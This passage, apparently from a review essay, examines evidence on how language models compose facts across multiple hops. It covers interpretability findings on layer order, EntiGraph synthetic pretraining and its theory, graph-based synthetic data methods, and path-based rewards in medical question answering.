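If a model walks from head to bridge to answer, the bridge should appear in its internal state before the answer does. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looked for this order in questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly. It used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state into a different prompt and lets the model put the content into words. These are the average layers at which each entity first became readable at the last token of the question in Llama 3:

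| Question | First bridge | Second bridge | Third bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 11.8 | – | – | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 17.8 | 15.3 | – | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

The answer appeared before the bridge entity, whereas a walk would reach the bridge first. GPT-J showed the expected order on two-hop questions, with the bridge at layer 7.8 and the answer at layer 8.4, but on three-hop questions the answer again came first.

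One possible reason is that the models had stored many of the answers directly. Another is that they represent an entity together with information about entities several steps away, as in the geometric accounts. But the order at the last token may differ from the order in which the model retrieved the facts, because attention can copy a finished result from an earlier position. At the last token of the starting entity's name, Llama 3's two-hop bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average, slightly before the answer at 5.2, as expected.

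A single model can also use both methods. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-step circuits and shortcut circuits. Average accuracy can't show how much each method contributes.

### What unknown training text leaves open

Two-hop questions are a poor test of the path sum. When each relation has one tail, the formula alone predicts that models will correctly answer all the questions they actually get wrong. Adding the assumption about written-out paths explains why models fail when the two facts are in separate documents, but it also wrongly predicts failure on the questions about fictional people and real programming languages, where models succeed.

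For most real facts, a defender of either view could appeal to the training data. A model might answer correctly because one page contained the whole path, or fail because the facts appeared too rarely in compositions. Both explanations are hard to refute without the training text.

None of these studies counts the paths between a head entity and an answer in a pretraining corpus or compares the number or length of such paths with accuracy. Sohee Yang and colleagues come closest by filtering out questions whose head entity and answer may appear together, but they don't measure how accuracy changes with the number of such appearances. ImplicitHop and Subramani's prompts vary the length of the path in the question, but that path may be quite different from the paths in the training text.

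OLMo 2, one of the models with a compositionality gap, has public training data, so researchers could directly test whether seeing complete paths in training improves two-hop accuracy. For each two-hop question, they could count the documents that state each single fact, those that mention the head and the answer without the bridge, and those that state the whole path. If complete paths matter in themselves, accuracy should rise with their number even among questions whose facts are equally familiar and whose head and answer appear together equally often. For missing triples, where several bridge entities can support the same answer, the same corpus could also show whether additional paths help, as path aggregation predicts.

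## Writing the paths into the training text

Counting the paths in a public corpus could show that they correlate with accuracy, but not that they cause it. A more direct test is to add text that connects facts to one another to the training data and see whether a model then infers more. If path aggregation is right, text that spells out the steps of a path should help a model reach a conclusion that the text doesn't state, whereas if models only memorise, it should help only with the links it states. Several groups have generated text of this kind, usually to teach a model the contents of a small collection of documents, but their experiments rarely distinguish between the two predictions.

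### A theory in which training only memorises

Zitong Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) introduced EntiGraph in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. (Sohee Yang, a different researcher, led the 2024 studies of two-hop questions.) In EntiGraph, one language model writes new text for another to train on. The first model lists the main entities in a document and, with the document still in its prompt, writes about how two or three of them are related. If the document links A to B in one sentence and B to C in another, the new text can link A to C directly.

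Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a mathematical model in which training involves no inference. There are V entities, and the source documents contain a link from x to y with probability p = λ/V, independently for every ordered pair, so each entity has about λ outgoing links on average. The links have a direction but no relation labels. After training on the source documents, the language model has stored only the links they contain.

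The program that generates new text then works in rounds:

1. It picks an ordered pair (x, y) at random from the V(V − 1) possible pairs.
2. It looks for the shortest path from x to y in the graph of source links. If there is no path, the round ends.
3. Otherwise, it adds a link from x to every later entity on the path, including y.

Suppose the source contains the chain a → b → c → d → e. A round that picks a and d adds links from a to c and from a to d. The language model memorises the new links, and its accuracy is the share of all ordered pairs that it has linked. The program that writes the text combines the facts and the trained model only stores the results, whereas in path aggregation the trained model combines the facts.

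### The deductive closure as a ceiling

Two entities can gain a link only if the source graph contains a path from one to the other. If every path counts as a deduction, the pairs joined by paths make up the deductive closure of the source, meaning everything that follows from it. More synthetic text brings the model closer to this limit but can't take it past the limit.

To find the limit, start at x and follow links forward. Each entity leads to a random number of new ones, λ on average, so the search either dies out early or spreads through a large part of the graph. Let ρ be the probability that it dies out. This happens only if the search from each entity next to x also dies out, which for a large random graph gives

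$$\rho=e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

The probability ρ that the search dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. A backward search from y also dies out with probability ρ. If both searches spread, they almost certainly meet, so a path from x to y exists with probability (1 − ρ)².

| Average links per entity, λ | Probability of dying out, ρ | Share of pairs with a path, (1 − ρ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
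| 2 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

The published formula also adds the initial density p. In the case that Yang and colleagues simulate, with 100 entities and λ = 3, p is 0.03, which raises the total from 0.88 to 0.91. This slightly overstates the ceiling, because the 0.88 already includes the pairs that the source links directly. The error disappears in large graphs, where p approaches zero.

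The ceiling is meaningful only if a path between two entities implies a fact about them. France borders Spain, and Spain's capital is Madrid, so a path leads from France to Madrid, but no simple fact about France and Madrid follows from it. With only five links per entity, 99% of all pairs count as deducible in the model. A deductive closure based only on the rules that path aggregation identifies as useful would usually be much smaller than the set of connected pairs.

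### Fast links and slow links

Some links appear sooner than others. In the five-entity chain, a round adds the link from a to c if it picks a together with c, d or e, since all three paths pass through c. It adds the link from a to e only if it picks exactly that pair. There are 20 ordered pairs, so after 20 rounds the probabilities are:

| Missing link | Pairs that would add it | Chance of having been added |
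|---|---|---|
| a to c | 3 | 1 − (17/20)²⁰ ≈ 96% |
| a to d | 2 | 1 − (18/20)²⁰ ≈ 88% |
| a to e | 1 | 1 − (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 64% |

In general, if k of the V(V − 1) pairs would add a link, the link is still missing after t rounds with probability (1 − k/(V(V − 1)))ᵗ. This falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on k. If μ(k) is the share of connected pairs with a given k, the expected accuracy is a mixture of exponentials:

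$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+(1-\rho)^2\left(1-\sum_k\mu(k)\left(1-\frac{k}{V(V-1)}\right)^{t}\right)$$

The curve has three phases. At first, almost every path adds new links, and accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Growth then slows, because the links that many paths share are already in place and the rest depend on a few particular pairs. Finally, accuracy levels off at the ceiling. For λ = 3, Yang and colleagues' approximation puts two thirds of the connected pairs in the slowest group, with k = 1. By this formula, one round for every ten possible pairs links about 22% of the connected pairs. Ten times as many rounds link 74%, and thirty times as many link 97%.

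Yang and colleagues also prove looser bounds that don't depend on the approximation. The lower bound follows from k being at least 1 for every connected pair. The upper bound uses the average k, which is the average length of a shortest path, about log V / log λ. With 100 entities and λ = 3, this is about 4.2, and after one round per possible pair, the share of connected pairs with links is between roughly 63% and 98%.

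### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

Yang and colleagues ran the experiment on QuALITY, a reading test with 4,609 four-option questions about 265 articles and short books. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text. They then trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, mixing in some general web text to limit forgetting.

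| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 39.49% |
| GPT-4, without the articles | 51.30% |
| Llama 3 8B, after EntiGraph training | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training, with retrieved passages | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B, after EntiGraph training, with retrieved passages | 62.60% |

Training on the source articles alone made Llama less accurate than before. Training on paraphrases of the articles improved accuracy, but more slowly than EntiGraph did. The researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, so the two methods were not compared at EntiGraph's full 455 million.

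The improvement is large, but the test doesn't isolate inference. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option, so it didn't have to combine facts in one forward pass. Some questions also ask about facts that the articles state directly, and EntiGraph text could help with those just by repeating the facts in many contexts.

A further comparison suggests that the graph may not be essential. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the articles as questions and answers, without choosing pairs of entities or laying out explicit paths. Accuracy rose very sharply with only 28 million tokens of this text, and they describe EntiGraph's performance as similar. They prefer EntiGraph because it doesn't target one kind of test and costs less per token. The question-and-answer text cost more than $5,000 to generate.

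### Other processes with the same curve

The accuracy of the EntiGraph model grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, and a mixture of exponentials fitted the results closely. This fit is weak evidence for the theory, because the formula excludes very little when the shares μ(k) and the rates are free to vary. Sergei Bernstein proved that such mixtures can represent any curve that approaches its limit ever more slowly, as long as its higher derivatives also alternate in sign. Most ordinary curves of diminishing returns meet this condition.

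The logarithm isn't a distinctive prediction either, since Yang and colleagues point out that their result for the middle phase holds for any well-behaved increasing function that flattens out. They chose the logarithm partly because it matched their experiment. Accuracy showed no sign of levelling off by 455 million tokens, so the experiment did not test the ceiling.

A process without any paths could produce the same curve. Suppose every answer is already in an article, and each new batch of synthetic text restates it with some probability, higher for central facts than for minor ones. If the model learns an answer the first time it sees it restated, its expected accuracy is again a mixture of exponentials. Measuring each link separately would be more informative, because the theory predicts that links on many shortest paths appear first. Researchers could calculate k for each question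 and check whether the model learns the answers in that order.

Even if the theory is right about EntiGraph, it doesn't support path aggregation. A language model that could combine the links A–B and B–C by itself would need the A–C text much less. Under the memorisation assumption, text that puts A–B and B–C side by side without stating A–C should not help at all, whereas the random-walk account predicts that it should. EntiGraph's text can both trace the connection and state its conclusion. Karmim and colleagues' composed sentences fit the memorisation assumption better, because they raised two-hop accuracy only when they left out the bridge and thus stated the implied fact outright.

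To separate the two effects, researchers could use EntiGraph text to repeat Balesni and colleagues' comparison of separate and shared documents, and add a third version that states only the conclusion.

### Better controls, and walks between documents

Since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the EntiGraph text, Llama might have learned from GPT-4's knowledge instead of from the articles. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the model being trained, write 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4 Turbo's text, but it rose at the same rate with each doubling and ended higher than GPT-4 scored without the articles. The method therefore works without a stronger model to write the text, although using one improves accuracy.

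Yang also checked 150 sentences from the GPT-4 text. About 53% were subjective, and the articles supported 94% of the others. On a second collection, 15 lecture transcripts totaling 124,000 tokens, EntiGraph raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%. To see whether variety of wording might explain EntiGraph's advantage, Yang measured how much of the synthetic text copied word sequences from the articles. For two-token sequences, the overlap was 23.4% for EntiGraph and 21.4% for paraphrases, and for eight-token sequences both were close to zero. Paraphrases therefore departed from the original wording about as much as EntiGraph did. But this comparison with the articles doesn't measure how much the synthetic texts repeat one another, which could matter more after hundreds of rewrites.

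EntiGraph connects entities only within a document. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extends this across documents. It links two entities if they occur in the same paragraph, then follows these links from one document to another, favouring paragraphs similar to the starting one. GPT-4o-mini turns the collected paragraphs into a connected narrative, followed by a question and a step-by-step answer. For entities with few links, the program instead picks random pairs, and GPT-4o-mini compares the two entities in each pair.

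They tested the method on questions that combine evidence from several news articles. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 55.3% correctly without extra training. The synthetic text was either 1.5 or 4.5 times as long as the articles:

| Synthetic text | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of randomly paired entities | 63.7% | 62.6% |
| Narratives along paths | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| Both | 70.9% | 74.1% |

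EntiGraph text gave only limited gains on these questions, as we would expect if links between documents matter. On QuALITY, where each article stands alone, it did slightly better than the new method. The random comparisons serve as a control because they present facts from the articles without following any path. They account for more than half of the gain from path narratives at the smaller size and about two fifths at the larger. The paths may explain the rest, but the path texts also contain worked questions and answers, which resemble the test.

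At 4.5 times the original length, accuracy fell as the paths got longer, from 74.0% with one-hop paths to 71.9% with two-hop paths and 69.3% with three-hop paths. At nine times, an equal mixture of one-hop and two-hop paths did best, with 76.1%. A one-hop path already brings two paragraphs together, which may be all that many of the questions require. The knowledge-graph experiments also had a best walk length, but here a language model rewrote each path, and it may connect a long series of paragraphs less accurately.

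*Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) also chooses paths through a graph first and then has a teacher model put them into words. It lists several other recent projects that also choose the paths before writing the text and report a benefit.

The most literal use of random walks comes from medicine. Touchent and de La Clergerie (2026), in *OntoBook*, generated walks of 8 to 20 steps over French medical classifications, which record links such as the one between type 2 diabetes and a kidney disease it can cause. A large language model rewrote the walks as textbook prose. The researchers then trained a 149-million-parameter encoder, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and tested how well it assigned diagnostic codes to clinical documents. The scores are F1 averaged over three tests. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that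 are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds.

| Extra training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7 |
| Filling in words in the raw walks | 48.1 |
| Filling in words in the textbook prose | 48.7 |
| The same, plus naming the relation between two codes | 52.5 |

Walks alone added at most one point, small compared with the variation between runs on one of the tests. Most of the gain came with the second task, in which the training data explicitly label the relation between two codes. If written paths were enough for a model to learn what they imply, the first two kinds of training should have helped more. But the result is only modest evidence against path aggregation, because the encoder doesn't learn by next-token prediction and the test involves classifying documents, not inferring missing links.

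### Recombining the steps of written solutions

Xinyi Wang and colleagues also tried to turn the theory from their 2024 path-aggregation study into a training method. They reasoned that if models learn from walks over a graph of facts, they might also learn from walks over a graph of reasoning steps. They built such a graph from questions with step-by-step solutions.

To represent a step, they ran a pretrained model on the question and all the steps so far, then averaged its internal vectors. They sorted these vectors into 100 groups with a standard clustering method and used the groups as nodes. A walk starts at a random step in a random node and copies that step and some of the steps that follow it in the same solution. It then jumps to a random step in the same node as the last copied step, usually from a different solution, and continues this way until it reaches its maximum length.

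In one dataset, for example, a node contained steps that calculate a starting quantity, and many of these led to steps that multiply it. A walk could start with a step calculating that Ben collected 12 shells, jump to one about Emily selling 60 oranges, and continue with Alice selling twice as many. The resulting text supports no new conclusion about the shells, but it shows which kinds of calculation tend to follow one another. A path in this graph is therefore quite different from one that links France to its region.

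Wang and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps on such walks and 2,000 steps on the original solutions. They trained the comparison models on the original solutions for all 2,500 steps. The GSM8K, AQUA and SVAMP datasets contain math problems, StrategyQA contains questions that each require several facts, and LogicalDeduction contains logic puzzles. Each cell gives accuracy without and with the walks, in percent.

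| Model | GSM8K | AQUA | SVAMP | StrategyQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.8 → 26.1 | 31.4 → 33.9 | 56.4 → 60.3 | 54.2 → 56.3 | 50.7 → 51.6 |
| Yi 6B | 32.2 → 33.1 | 37.0 → 39.8 | 65.8 → 67.0 | 65.8 → 70.0 | 62.2 → 63.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.8 → 28.5 | 30.0 → 34.6 | 53.3 → 55.8 | 58.4 → 63.7 | 55.3 → 56.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.1 → 41.2 | 35.0 → 37.4 | 66.4 → 69.0 | 69.5 → 71.2 | 55.7 → 57.7 |

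The walks helped in all 20 comparisons, by 2 to 3 points on average for each model. Some individual differences are too small to mean much. For example, AQUA's standard test set has only 254 questions, so a gain of 4.6 points is about 12 questions. But 20 gains out of 20 would be very unlikely if the walks had no effect.

Wang and colleagues also varied the walk length on the three mathematical datasets. The best maximum was 10 steps for AQUA and GSM8K and 5 for SVAMP. Written solutions average 4.79 steps in AQUA, 3.72 in GSM8K and 1.36 in SVAMP. The researchers suggest that problems with shorter solutions benefit from shorter walks, but three datasets can't establish this relationship. Since SVAMP solutions rarely have more than one or two steps, even a five-step walk must usually combine several unrelated problems.

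Walks with several steps were always better than walks with one. This could mean that the new combinations help, or that intact pieces of a solution are better training text than isolated steps. Training on pieces of the original solutions without any jumps would distinguish between the two explanations.

Ordinary data augmentation is another possible explanation. Training repeatedly on a small dataset can lead a model to memorise it, and almost any sensible variation of the examples may reduce this. The comparison models saw only the original solutions, while the others also saw rearranged ones. To show that the graph matters, Wang and colleagues would need a version that jumps to a random step anywhere in the data. The nearest substitute in the paper is a graph with few nodes, where steps in the same node have less in common. These are average accuracies for Llama 2 7B on the mathematical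 datasets:

| Number of nodes | Training steps on walks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 36.7% |
| 10 | 500 | 37.3% |
| 50 | 500 | 37.1% |
| 100 | 500 | 39.6% |
| 200 | 500 | 36.7% |
| 100 | 200 | 37.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 36.3% |

With 10 nodes, the walks raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which suggests that loosely matched jumps are not enough. But accuracy doesn't rise steadily as the nodes become more specific, and with 200 nodes the gain disappears. Wang and colleagues think the gain disappears because there are too few steps per node. They attribute the drop at 1,000 training steps to the model picking up the walks' abrupt changes of subject.

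The setting with 100 nodes and 500 steps is the best in both series, so one unusually good result could have created both peaks. The other three models also improved with this setting, so luck is unlikely to explain everything. But none of them trained on randomly joined pieces, so their gains don't show whether matching the steps was necessary.

### Rewarding a model for naming the path

Researchers can also reward a model for producing a path, rather than writing the path into the training text. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this with medical questions generated from paths through UMLS. They first trained Qwen3 14B on 19,660 multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more. In this second stage, the model generates its own reasoning and answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more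 likely. All the training questions came from paths of one to three hops, while the test included paths of four and five.

The score has two parts. A right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1. The second part depends on how many words from the names of the path's entities appear in the model's reasoning:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{path words that appear in the reasoning}}{\text{all path words}}$$

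The model receives 1.2 times the coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two path words appear, minus a penalty for repetition, up to a maximum of 1.5. A wrong answer whose reasoning mentions everything on the path therefore scores 0.5, more than a right answer whose reasoning mentions nothing on it. Such cases are probably rare. If both answers mention at least two path words, the right one scores higher unless its coverage is more than 0.92 lower.

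This measure doesn't check whether the model connects the entities correctly or in order. It can also count words that the reasoning repeats from the question. In one published example, the five-hop path includes the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model reaches the right answer without mentioning it. The model reasons that anabolic steroids can cause birth defects, so the patient would need contraception. So a question generated from a five-hop path may take far fewer than five steps to answer.

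The rewarded model was more accurate than a model given only the first kind of training, using all 24,660 questions, by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions. It reached 89.33% on five-hop questions, its best result at any length. Kansal and Jha see this as a sign that it had learned to compose facts. But if each hop added a step that could fail, accuracy should fall with length, so the rise suggests that the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty here.

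The test questions don't appear to be copies of training examples. Only 1% of them shared a chain of three triples with a training question, and the model did slightly worse on these (78.4%) than on questions that shared none (82.0%). But most test questions shared at least one triple with the training set, so the test mainly covers new combinations of familiar facts rather than unfamiliar entities.

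To find out how much the path reward contributes, Kansal and Jha tried different rewards on the 8-billion-parameter version of the model:

| Reward after the first stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.86% |
| Path words only | 79.29% |
| Right answers only | 79.46% |
| Right answers, with a large penalty for wrong ones | 79.54% |
| Path words and right answers, without the penalty | 68.03% |
| Path words and right answers, with the penalty | 82.20% |

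A reward that doesn't use the graph accounts for 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained by the best combination. Adding a reward for path words raises accuracy by another 2.7 points when wrong answers carry a large penalty, but lowers it by 11.4 points when they don't. Because the effect varies so much, confirming the 2.7-point gain would take several training runs. The path reward works surprisingly well by itself, perhaps because reasoning that names the relevant diseases and drugs is more likely to be correct.

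The paper reports these comparisons only for all questions combined, so they don't show whether the path reward is responsible for the gains on longer paths. Separate tables for two, three, four and five hops would show this. If the path reward trains the model to compose facts, its advantage over a simple right-or-wrong reward should grow beyond three hops.
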